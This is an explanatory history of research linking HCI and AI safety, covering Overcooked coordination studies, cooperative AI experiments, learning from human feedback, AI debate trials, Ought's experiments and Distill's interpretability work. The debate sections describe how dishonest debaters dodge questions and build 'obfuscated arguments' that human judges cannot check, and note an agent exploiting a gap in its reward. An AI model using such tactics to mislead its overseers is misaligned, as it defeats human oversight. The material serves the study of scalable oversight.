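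In 2019, self-play was producing agents that beat human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues argued that this success would not carry over to cooperation. An agent that plans for the best possible play does better than expected when an opponent makes a mistake, but when a partner makes one, both do worse. In their illustration, a competitive agent received 7 points instead of the expected 3, and a cooperative agent received 1 instead of the expected 8.

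The Berkeley researchers tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers used five kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks bump into each other, and in Coordination Ring they have to circulate without blocking the way. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is closer to some of the supplies. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can finish a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them around it, though this is not obvious at first.

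Carroll and colleagues compared three ways of training an agent to work with people. The first agent learned by self-play. The second came from a population of three agents that trained with one another, and altered copies of the best agent regularly replaced the worst. For the third, they recorded pairs of people playing the cooking game, which gave 12 to 17 usable games per kitchen, and trained a simple model to imitate them. The agent then practiced with that model as its partner.

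Sixty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent that had practiced with imitations of people scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. On average it did significantly better than either, and in some kitchens it also did better than two people playing together. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people adapt. For example, they learned which route a self-play agent always took from the pot and kept out of its way.

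The result is less certain than the headline figures suggest. Many participants mostly watched the AI or got in its way, apparently to see what would happen. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, either for this reason or because the recording was broken. When they included the uncooperative games, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06). Excluding them made sense for a study of coordination, but an HCI researcher might have analyzed them separately, because people often test the limits of a new machine and a kitchen robot would have to cope with that.

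Carroll and colleagues compared the agents only by score, which can be high even when one team member does all the adjusting. They did not measure workload, trust or satisfaction, although their observations suggest that these would have differed between agents. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents would usually go only one way around and kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way. In one version of Asymmetric Advantages, the agent trained with a model that imitated people left most of the hard work to its partner.

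In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer raised an objection from the human-centered side, that the main idea was "quite well-studied" in human-robot interaction. The reviewer then accepted the reply that applying it to deep reinforcement learning was new. Carroll and colleagues had said much the same in their paper. They cited Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report on augmenting human intellect, a founding text of HCI, but not Horvitz. Their study brought a lesson from a field that works with people to machine learning researchers who had been training agents without people.

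### What newer studies found

Machine learning researchers took up the game far more widely than any meeting report or charter in this history. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 700 papers had used Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners by November 2026. DeepMind's agents were among the first to improve on the 2019 agents, which are now of historical interest.

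Newer work has also weakened the case for human data. Carroll and colleagues had guessed that self-play might work better if an agent had to learn many kitchens instead of one. Jha and colleagues later found that this alone can produce agents that cooperate well with people. Zhang and colleagues went further and trained an agent with many self-play partners across many computer-generated kitchens, then tested it with 73 people in two of the original kitchens, which it had never seen. It scored higher than five competing agents. None of the six had learned from human games, so the experiment does not settle whether such data would still help.

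*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which tested AI agents with 40 participants, reports that the agents generally scored lower with people than with other AI agents. It attributes this to differences in how well the participants knew the game.

Assistance games took longer to reach human participants. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, explained in *AssistanceZero* (2025) why so few people had used them. The robot must plan while uncertain about the goal, which quickly becomes too much to compute, and it needs a realistic model of how people respond. Earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. The team built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, in which an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan.

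Each participant built the same house with different helpers and rated them out of 5. The assistance-game agent averaged 3.1, an agent trained to imitate a human helper 1.7, and an expert human helper, Overcooked study lead author Micah Carroll, 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game agent than when they built alone. They liked that it learned from corrections. If the agent built a wall too high and the player broke one block, it sometimes removed the other wrong blocks.

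### What HCI took up

Some researchers on design and interfaces have adopted the assistance game. *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design* (2021) includes it among the methods for building software that works alongside a designer and infers the designer's goals. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) describes it as influential in both human-centered AI and alignment, and connects it to the work of Don Norman and Jakob Nielsen, two of the best-known writers on usability. It also reverses the model, so that the designer already knows what the user wants and has to make the right action easy to find, which is the more common problem in HCI. Two papers are not enough to show that the idea is common in the field.

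Overcooked has mostly brought HCI's methods to people who train agents. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) followed each game with questions on workload, trust, fluency, coordination and satisfaction. It measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire from human factors research that covers factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration. *NestRL* (2026) gave the same index to 25 participants after every round. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) surveyed 30 people on how effective their team had been, and some teams had two people and one AI. Zhang and colleagues asked about frustration and interference, and people rated their agent better than the others on both. These surveys cover what the 2019 study left out, but they are short and follow a few minutes of play, so they provide little evidence of whether trust would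 last through a month of shared work.

Researchers now also use the game to study people. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), software for running behavioral experiments online, reuses the Berkeley graphics. In its demonstration, people who cooked with an AI tended to take over delivering the dishes and leave the onions to the AI. The team's score stayed about the same, so scores alone would not have revealed the change.

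## Experiments on human-AI cooperation at DeepMind

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google owns, had separate teams for AI safety and human-AI interaction, whereas one laboratory at Berkeley worked on both safety and human-robot interaction. DeepMind's safety researchers, including Jan Leike, set out the problem of agent alignment in 2018. The people who had agents play with human partners came mostly from psychology, neuroscience or multi-agent research, the study of how several agents behave together. The teams knew each other, and Leike and Edward Hughes, a multi-agent researcher, were co-authors on a 2019 paper about training agents to follow instructions. But the three main experiments of 2021 and 2022 have no author known mainly for alignment or HCI.

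### An agenda for cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020), a long research agenda for a workshop at NeurIPS in December 2020, explained how the multi-agent researchers saw both fields. It proposed that AI researchers should help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Allan Dafoe worked at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and the other seven authors worked at DeepMind. They thanked Bostrom, Eric Horvitz, DeepMind's Multi-Agent team and Rohin Shah, the second author of Berkeley's Overcooked study, and gave special thanks to Leike and two others.

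They argued that machine learning researchers had spent too much effort on games such as chess and Go, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They roughly estimated that 10% to 15% of machine learning papers' citations to multi-agent work were to work on such games, compared with 2% for economics papers. They wanted more work on four things that cooperation needs: understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments they can rely on, and building institutions.

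To illustrate the first, they imagined two researchers choosing what to work on. One prefers problem C whatever the other does. The other gains 1 from working together on either C or D, gains nothing from working on D alone, and loses 0.1 by working on C alone. The second researcher should therefore choose C only if more than about 52% sure that the first will. Without that confidence, the second researcher picks D and both lose out. HCI and safety researchers were often in a similar position. They had no objection to working on a joint problem but knew little about what the other side was working on.

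Dafoe and colleagues drew on research into human-machine interaction to argue that designers must allow for how people think and behave. They cited Don Norman on how people might interact with agents, Anca Dragan on robot movements that people can interpret, and Ben Shneiderman's textbook on interface design. They gave the example of self-driving cars, which coped well with each other but struggled with human drivers who inch forward at intersections. They also took from safety research methods for learning what people want, including the assistance game, and the warning that learning algorithms often find unintended solutions.

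They wrote that human-machine interaction and alignment deal with "vertical" coordination, in which a machine should serve the one person in charge, while their own field, cooperative AI, is mainly about "horizontal" coordination, in which several parties have wishes that count. For example, an assistant faces a vertical problem when it answers email as its owner would like. Two assistants face a horizontal problem when they settle a meeting time for two busy owners, a case that participants at The Hastings Center had worried about in 2018.

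No other document from these years treats the two communities as neighboring fields doing the same kind of work. They did have a lot in common from the perspective of multi-agent research. But Dafoe and colleagues wrote that both "relatively underprioritize" trust, which is hard to accept about human-machine interaction, since the Partnership on AI had reviewed 78 articles on trust between people and AI only a year earlier. Dafoe and colleagues probably meant the narrower subject of trust between parties whose interests conflict.

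This agenda comes closer to meeting the test of a jointly signed agenda than anything from the meetings, since a researcher from an institute concerned with long-term risk signed it alongside people who ran experiments with human players. However, no HCI researcher signed it. Those who took it up came largely from the same circles. Shah, Dragan and Stuart Russell co-wrote a workshop paper on assistance games, and Gillian Hadfield, who had taken part at The Hastings Center, gave a talk on norms. In 2021 Hadfield and Horvitz, who was again the main link to HCI, wrote a commentary for Nature with four of the agenda's authors. A new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, also began to support the field that year.

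### Fictitious co-play

The Berkeley team had found that an agent cooperates better with people if it first practices with imitations of them. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) suspected that variety among the practice partners mattered more than their resemblance to people. They tested this in the same five kitchens, with tomatoes instead of onions. Their method, fictitious co-play, has four steps.

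1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. They differ only in the random numbers that set the starting values of their neural networks.
2. Save copies of each agent during training, and keep three of them: the untrained agent, one that earns about half the final score, and the finished agent. This makes a pool of 96 partners.
3. Freeze the partners, so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent by having it play with partners drawn at random from the pool.

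Two cooks who meet face to face can pass each other if both step to their left or both step to their right. An agent that has only played with itself settles on one habit and plays as if every partner shares it. Agents trained separately settle on different habits, so a new agent trained with them learns to handle several. The half-trained and untrained copies of these agents stand in for people who are still learning the game, and saving them requires no extra training. The partners are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

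The agent cooperated much better when its training pool included unskilled partners. With a program that imitated human players, teams delivered 10.6 dishes per game when the agent had trained on the full pool, and 4.7 when it had trained only with finished agents. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Increasing the number of original agents in the pool from 4 to 32 raised deliveries with the human imitation from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 raised them only to 10.8.

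Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with a shuffled series of agents and earned 10 cents per dish. After every second game, they rated which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most dishes on average, significantly more than teams with agents trained through self-play, in a population, or with a partner that imitated people. The agent also got stuck less often. One participant noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others waited for the person to move.

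People also preferred this agent to each of the others, but its lead over the agent trained with an imitation of people was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). That imitation was also trained on little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games between people in each kitchen, fewer than half as many as the Berkeley team, and used half of this data to train the imitation. The study shows that an agent can cooperate well with people without learning from human data, which was a surprise in 2021. It is weaker evidence that human data adds nothing, and Strouse and colleagues suggested combining the two methods.

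The kitchens also have a fixed goal that both players know, so an agent trained this way doesn't have to find out what its partner wants, which is the main problem in an assistance game. Shah, who had by then joined DeepMind to work on alignment, commented on a draft of the paper. Strouse and colleagues wrote that their method doesn't guarantee that an agent will act in line with its partner's preferences or welfare, and proposed adjusting such agents with data on what people prefer. They also suggested generating new kitchens by computer, which Zhang and colleagues did in a 2026 follow-up study.

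### What people prefer apart from the score

In one comparison, participants delivered about as many dishes with the agent trained in a population as with the one trained with a model that imitated people, but they clearly preferred the second. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) tried to explain such preferences. Kevin McKee of DeepMind had worked on both the agenda and the cooking study. Susan Fiske, a psychologist at Princeton, was known for showing that people quickly judge each other by how warm and how competent they seem.

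In the game, Coins, two players of different colors share a small room where coins of both colors appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2. The pair's total therefore rises by 1 when a player takes a coin of their own color and falls by 1 otherwise, so two players who take every coin they can end up with a combined score of about zero.

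McKee and colleagues trained agents to maximize

*U* = *r*₁ cos *θ* + *r*₂ sin *θ*,

where *r*₁ is the agent's own reward and *r*₂ the other player's. At *θ* = 0° the agent is selfish, and every coin is worth 1 to it. At 45° it gives both players equal weight, so a coin of its own color is worth about 0.71 and a coin of the wrong color about −0.71. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half its moves with random ones, which gave them four agents in all.

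In the first study, 101 people played 12 one-minute games with the four agents. After each game they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent their partner was, and after every second game they said which of the last two partners they preferred. In the second study, with 99 people, every coin gave each player 2 points more than in the first, so nobody could lose points. In the third study, each of 301 people played once with one agent and then, instead of stating a preference, chose whether to play the next round with it or alone.

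The ratings predicted people's preferences better than their scores did. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the ratings reached 0.44 and the scores 0.36 in the first study. In the third, where people had to choose, the figures were 0.24 and 0.10. Most of the ratings' predictive power came from warmth. Some players felt guilty about taking coins from an agent that was "too nice", and one wanted to download the program's code and erase a selfish agent from the game.

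In the first two studies, people liked a partner less the more competent it seemed, and in the third, perceived competence made no difference. McKee and colleagues had not expected this and left the explanation open. The rules of the game may be enough to explain it, because a skilled selfish agent takes more of the other player's coins than a clumsy one does, and people did prefer the clumsy one. A skilled partner should be more welcome in a kitchen where both cooks want the same soup.

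McKee and colleagues described warmth as a judgment of how well another's goals match one's own. This is close to alignment, but they measured an impression that people formed in a minute of play. Safety researchers need to know whether the goals really match, including when a system could gain by appearing friendlier than it is. McKee and colleagues suggested training agents on people's preferences but recognized part of this problem, warning that a measure often stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

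### A vote on how to share money

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to design a rule for sharing money that people would prefer and vote for. A majority would thus decide whose preferences count, a question that Leike and his coauthors had left open in 2018.

In their game, four players receive coins in every round. One always gets 10, and the other three each get the same smaller amount, or 10 in the equal version. Each player keeps some coins and puts the rest into a common fund, which grows by 60%. A referee then divides the fund. If everyone gets an equal share, a player who puts in one coin gets only 0.4 back, although the group gains 0.6, so each player earns more by keeping their coins and letting others contribute.

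The table applies three traditional rules to one round in which the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each poor player contributes both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

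Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in this example gets back half of the 5 coins put in. Rich players in the experiment responded predictably by contributing little, which left less for everyone.

Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. They then trained the AI referee by trial and error to win the votes of these simulated players. They tested the referee with new groups of people, used the data to improve the simulation, and trained the referee again. In the final experiments, people played ten rounds under each of two referees and then voted for one to run the last four rounds. Each referee's chance of being chosen equaled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

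| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes | Share for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
| AI rule trained on simulated selfish players | 736 | 57% |
| Human referees | 244 | 63% |

The winning rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared when the players were most unequal. The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They rewarded poor players too little for contributing a large share of their coins.

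Data from real people did matter in this game. The rival AI rule was trained the same way, except that its simulated players maximized only their own winnings. It paid nearly everything to the three poor players, who could outvote the rich one. Real rich players then stopped contributing, and the poor players lost too. When everyone started with the same amount, the two AI rules did equally well. Fictitious co-play had worked without human data in a game where both players had the same goal, but once interests diverged, an agent needed to account for how people react to treatment they dislike.

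Koster and colleagues acknowledged that a majority can vote to exploit a minority, and that their method would share this flaw. They also denied that they were recommending government by AI. The players in their experiments could choose between two finished rules but could not discuss them or propose others. HCI researchers who practice participatory design would have involved the players earlier. The closest the study came to an HCI evaluation was a set of seven questions after the vote, such as which referee was fairer and which was more predictable.

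### What the researchers cited, and who read them

All four works discuss alignment and deal with people who work or play with machines. We can see how much the researchers used each literature by counting the references to works from HCI or human-robot interaction venues and the references to works on alignment.

| Work | References | HCI and human-robot venues | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe and colleagues | About 475 | 3 | About 15 |
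| Strouse and colleagues | 72 | 3 | 4 |
| McKee and colleagues | 86 | 3 | 1 |
| Koster and colleagues (main text) | 41 | 1 | 2 |

Counting citations by venue understates how much the four papers drew on research on people and machines. It leaves out Norman's article and Shneiderman's textbook, which the agenda cites, and an article on how to make automation a "team player", which the cooking study cites. David Woods, the resilience engineer invited to Garrison, co-wrote that article. Even so, the numbers are small, and none of the four reference lists includes Horvitz's 1999 principles, although Dafoe and colleagues thanked Horvitz.

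The three experimental papers cite a narrow range of alignment work too. All three cite Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind who writes about whose values AI should follow. Two also cite the 2017 paper on learning from human feedback that Leike wrote with Paul Christiano and others. Strouse and colleagues cite alignment work only in their discussion section, so it had no visible influence on the design of their experiment.

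The three experiments appeared at NeurIPS, at a conference on autonomous agents and in the journal Nature Human Behaviour. An HCI researcher who followed only HCI conferences could easily have missed them all. The fields also measured different things. DeepMind's researchers counted dishes, ratings and votes. Safety researchers wanted to know whether a system would accept correction, and human factors researchers wanted to know how soon a person would notice that it was failing. None of the three experiments tested either, although McKee's third study let people walk away from an agent they disliked.

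## Studies with human participants by AI safety teams

Safety researchers needed human participants for a different reason than DeepMind's multi-agent researchers did. They had begun to train AI on people's judgments, and mistakes in those judgments could become faults in the AI. HCI researchers already knew a good deal about how people behave when they teach a machine.

### Training an agent on comparisons

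Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could write a good scoring rule, such as a backflip. Their method, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learns from human feedback and runs three processes at once.

1. The agent acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
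2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the agent's reward.

If the reward model gives two clips the totals *R*₁ and *R*₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

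exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

For example, a lead of 2 points means a predicted preference of 88%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 88% to 84% and caps the prediction at 95% for any lead.

The method needed little human time. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and each experiment with real feedback required 30 minutes to five hours of their time. Simulated robots trained on about 700 comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true score, while Atari games used 5,500 comparisons. The researchers themselves taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

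The researchers also tried a simulated teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. On most Atari games, people taught the agent about as well as the simulated teacher or slightly worse. In the racing game Enduro, the agent learned better from human feedback than from the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress toward passing another car. In Qbert, the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips confused people. Most of the human results come from a single run per task, so these differences are only suggestive.

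Some of this work was interface design. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand even a very short clip, so they chose the shortest length at which the time people took to judge a clip grew in proportion to its length. They also found that feedback had to continue throughout training. When they collected it only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same volley indefinitely.

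### What earlier researchers knew about human teachers

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had already let people without programming skills train agents by approving or disapproving of what they did. Their system, TAMER, learns to predict the trainer's feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone ignored silence, since a silent trainer might be satisfied or might have stopped watching. They also allowed for human reaction times and expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved. In their Tetris experiment, they told trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training.

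Five years later, Knox joined three researchers who studied users of learning systems to write *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014). The article collects studies of interactive machine learning, in which a person repeatedly corrects a system and sees the effect at once. One part is headed "Users Are People, Not Oracles". In machine learning, an oracle is a source that supplies the right label on request. In one study, a robot's constant questions annoyed its human teachers, and some said they lost track of what they were teaching. In another, people used a mouse to reward a simulated cook for what it had just done, but they also rewarded objects they wanted it to use next, such as an empty bowl. The cook learned significantly better after the researchers changed the software to treat these rewards as guidance.

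People also praise more than they criticize, which can ruin training. Suppose a trainer gives a simulated frog an average of 0.2 points per step on its way to some water, plus 1 point when it arrives. A frog that goes straight there in 10 steps earns 3 points, while one that wanders for 50 steps without arriving earns 10. An agent that adds up its future rewards will therefore learn to stay away from the water. Knox and Stone confirmed this effect in experiments and designed an algorithm that avoids it.

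Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem, apparently unintentionally. They asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people's comparisons were more consistent. If a person overrates every clip by one point, *R*₁ and *R*₂ rise equally and the predicted preference stays the same. The researchers also stopped games from ending early, because an ending gives the agent a hint about the task. As a result, their agents had no early ending to avoid.

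Their handling of human error shows a difference that Amershi and colleagues had described. Machine learning researchers tend to build algorithms that work despite noisy answers, while HCI researchers try to reduce the noise by improving the interaction. The assumption that 10% of answers are random follows the first approach, and it does not account for systematic errors, such as when people misread a confusing clip in the same way.

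Christiano and colleagues cited some of this literature, including three works by Knox. One of these, the 2013 paper with Stone on long-term rewards, appeared at a conference on intelligent user interfaces. They also cited a paper from the main HCI conference about a website where people breed pictures together, but did not cite *Power to the People*, Horvitz or the cooking study. They described their method as a special case of the assistance game in which the person can act only by stating preferences.

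### A call for social scientists

Christiano's method works only if people can tell which behavior is better. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a method for tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two AI agents argue for different answers, a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a person could judge an argument they could never have produced.

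Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, gave the example of two agents debating where a user should go on vacation. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If neither has anything to add, Bali wins. The user has to recognize a good reply but doesn't need to know about passport services beforehand.

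Irving and Askell thought debate might magnify whatever abilities the judge already had. A judge who gives up a prejudice when it is pointed out would make better decisions, but one who enjoys having it confirmed would reward debaters for confirming it. Nobody knew which kind of judge most people would be. AI systems in 2019 could not yet debate in ordinary language, so they proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge.

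Irving and Askell acknowledged that using people as the debaters was a variant of HCI's "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine, and cited a 1983 paper from the main HCI conference. In their version, the judges would know that the debaters were people. They also cited a study, co-written by Dan Weld, second author of the 2019 guidelines, of an online system that improved crowd workers' answers by having those who disagreed argue with each other. But when they listed the fields that could help, they named psychology, cognitive science, economics and political science, with neuroscience and law as neighboring fields. They left out HCI, although its researchers routinely run experiments to see how people would use systems that do not exist yet.

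They had tried two small versions. In the first, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it before a judge who could not see it. Each debater could reveal one pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won by narrowing the disagreement to a spot so small that one pixel could settle it. Irving and Askell did not trust this result because a judge could also catch the liar by asking both debaters to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. People find it hard to invent details that fast, but an AI might not.

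The second version used questions from theoretical computer science. A layperson who watched the first debate misunderstood the question and sided with the dishonest debater, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who read the transcript picked the honest side. Irving and Askell made clear that both were informal trials with colleagues.

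OpenAI acted on the proposal. Irving and Askell announced that it was hiring full-time social scientists, and they continued to meet researchers from a behavioral science center at Stanford.

### OpenAI's debate trials

An OpenAI team ran debates between people in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe using puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge must say what happens to the water level when the ice melts (it stays the same). The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes of reading.

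The team first planned to show debate transcripts to many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and compare the results statistically. The workers rushed, so the team switched to careful judges who could question the debaters, but debates remained unreliable even when the judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case.

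Barnes and colleagues then worked much as interface designers do. They ran a few debates, identified what went wrong, changed the rules and tried again. To stop debaters from evading, they made each round focus on one disputed claim from the previous round. Dishonest debaters responded by making vague claims and deciding later what they had meant. The team then added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which claim would matter. Human debaters can't be copied as AI systems can, so they had to approximate this, for instance by playing in teams of two.

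The researchers could not solve the next problem, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated argument in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater picks a claim that would support the wrong answer and that has about an even chance of being true, then supports it with more claims of the same kind. The result is a long, plausible argument containing a mistake that neither debater can locate. If the argument has 200 steps and one mistake, checking 10 steps at random finds the mistake only 5% of the time. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

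Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, Barnes said methods like debate aim for an overseer who knows everything the model knows. Because of obfuscated arguments, debate seemed unable to achieve this for many important decisions. Supervisors might instead have to trust some of what a model had learned from data, and Barnes and Christiano expected machine learning experiments or theory to be more useful for studying that than experiments with people. Staffing probably mattered too, since Irving had moved to DeepMind in 2019 and Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021.

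A better interface would not have solved the problem, since the expert debaters could not find the mistake either. But the trials exposed a weakness in an alignment proposal before anyone relied on it, which is what Irving and Askell had hoped a negative result would do.

### Ought's divided arguments

Ought, a nonprofit research lab, studied whether many people could solve a hard problem together if each saw only a small part of it. If they could, an AI system might answer hard questions by combining many small steps that people can check. HCI researchers had divided tasks among crowd workers since about 2010, mostly to get useful work done. Ought (2018) built software for its experiments, including Mosaic, which passed questions and subquestions between participants.

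In its best-documented experiment, Ought (2020) had experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and write claims about them, roughly half of them true. The experts supported each claim with subclaims and short quotations, and other experts added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. Under this rule, if judges pass 90% of sound steps, a true claim that depends on four of them is accepted only 66% of the time.

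The table gives the results with the scoring settings that worked best at each level of detail.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, which makes the results in all three rows look better than they should. Other settings lowered accuracy with the most detailed arguments from 69% to 59% or 55%. People who saw only the claim still scored 55%. The judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned toward believing claims, even false ones.

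Some failures came from the format. In one case, the false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", and only details scattered through the review showed that they were older. The experts arguing against the claim could use only short quotations, so they couldn't point this out. Ought proposed letting them write explanations, improving the instructions, and allowing larger arguments.

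By late 2020, Ought had turned to building tools with language models, first for forecasting and later for searching research papers. The models could do some of the small steps that Ought had previously paid people to do. Because its research assistant, Elicit, had ordinary users, Ought went from testing alignment proposals to doing the kind of product design that HCI studies.

### Distill

Irving and Askell published their proposal in *Distill*, an online journal that began in 2016 and specialized in clear explanations of machine learning with interactive diagrams. Chris Olah, second author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, founded the journal with Shan Carter, who had made interactive graphics for The New York Times. The visualization researcher Arvind Satyanarayan handled the article's review, and Carter and another editor helped with its structure and diagrams.

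Olah, Satyanarayan, Carter and four others had also written *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. They combined pictures of what each part of an image classifier responds to with estimates of how much that part affects the output. Readers could explore, for example, how detecting floppy ears pushed the classifier toward "Labrador". In *Activation Atlas* (2019), Carter, Olah and three colleagues arranged thousands of such pictures on a map. The map suggested that the classifier partly confused great white sharks with baseballs, and pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a gray whale made the classifier label it "great white shark".

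These articles are clearer examples of joint papers than anything that came out of the workshops, because a safety researcher and visualization specialists designed the interfaces together. They were already colleagues at Google, but the journal let them publish work they could not have shown in an ordinary paper. Neither article tests whether the interfaces helped people predict a classifier's mistakes, an experiment that HCI reviewers would probably have requested.

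The editors paused *Distill* in July 2021. They said that the volunteers who ran it were burned out, and that it was hard to both help authors improve their articles and judge those articles impartially. They had also come to doubt that such articles needed a journal, because authors could publish them on their own websites. They did not mention any disagreement between the safety and visualization researchers.

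### Borrowing without a shared name

There is a good case that HCI and safety research connected here, and that people missed it because nobody called it a collaboration. Christiano and colleagues built on TAMER and cited it. Irving and Askell took their central method from HCI and acknowledged it. Learning from human feedback then became a standard way to turn language models into assistants, including ChatGPT in 2022, so hundreds of millions of people use technology that grew out of work on human teachers. The panels and charters seem unproductive by comparison.

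However, the algorithms reached AI safety teams more readily than the findings about people did. Knox and Stone were AI researchers, so TAMER reached Christiano's team mostly through machine learning. The OpenAI debate team discovered on its own that Mechanical Turk workers rush, although Aniket Kittur and colleagues had reported the problem at the main HCI conference in 2008 and found that adding questions with checkable answers greatly reduced it. OpenAI's call for social scientists also didn't lead to a lasting program with HCI researchers. Missing these findings probably mattered little for backflips, which anyone can judge at a glance, but mattered more once people were rating long answers that could be persuasive and wrong.

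### Debate studies since 2022

Early tests of debate on reading questions were discouraging. Showing people one argument for each of two answers did not make them more accurate, and *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found that adding counterarguments did not help either. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), Bowman still made AI debate with a human moderator his main agenda, and credited Irving, Askell and Barnes. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported better results in 2024, with people who read debates between language models answering 88% of questions correctly, compared with 60% without help.

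By 2025, researchers no longer needed people as debaters because AI models could fill that role, and they often used a weaker model as the judge too. Using an AI judge is cheaper but cannot show how people make mistakes. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) kept human judges and found that they assessed disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after an AI debate than with a single AI adviser. Irving, by then at the UK's AI Security Institute, used mathematical theory to work on the obfuscated argument problem. Through its alignment funding program, the institute again invited cognitive scientists to study how human judges make mistakes.

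## Comparing how the two communities used the same words

In the phrase "learning from human feedback", "feedback" means the judgments people give a machine. HCI researchers often use the word for information a system gives its user, such as a message confirming a booking. The context usually makes clear which sense is meant. But the two communities also use "alignment", "control", "trust" and "safety" differently, and some of those differences hide a disagreement about what the problem is.

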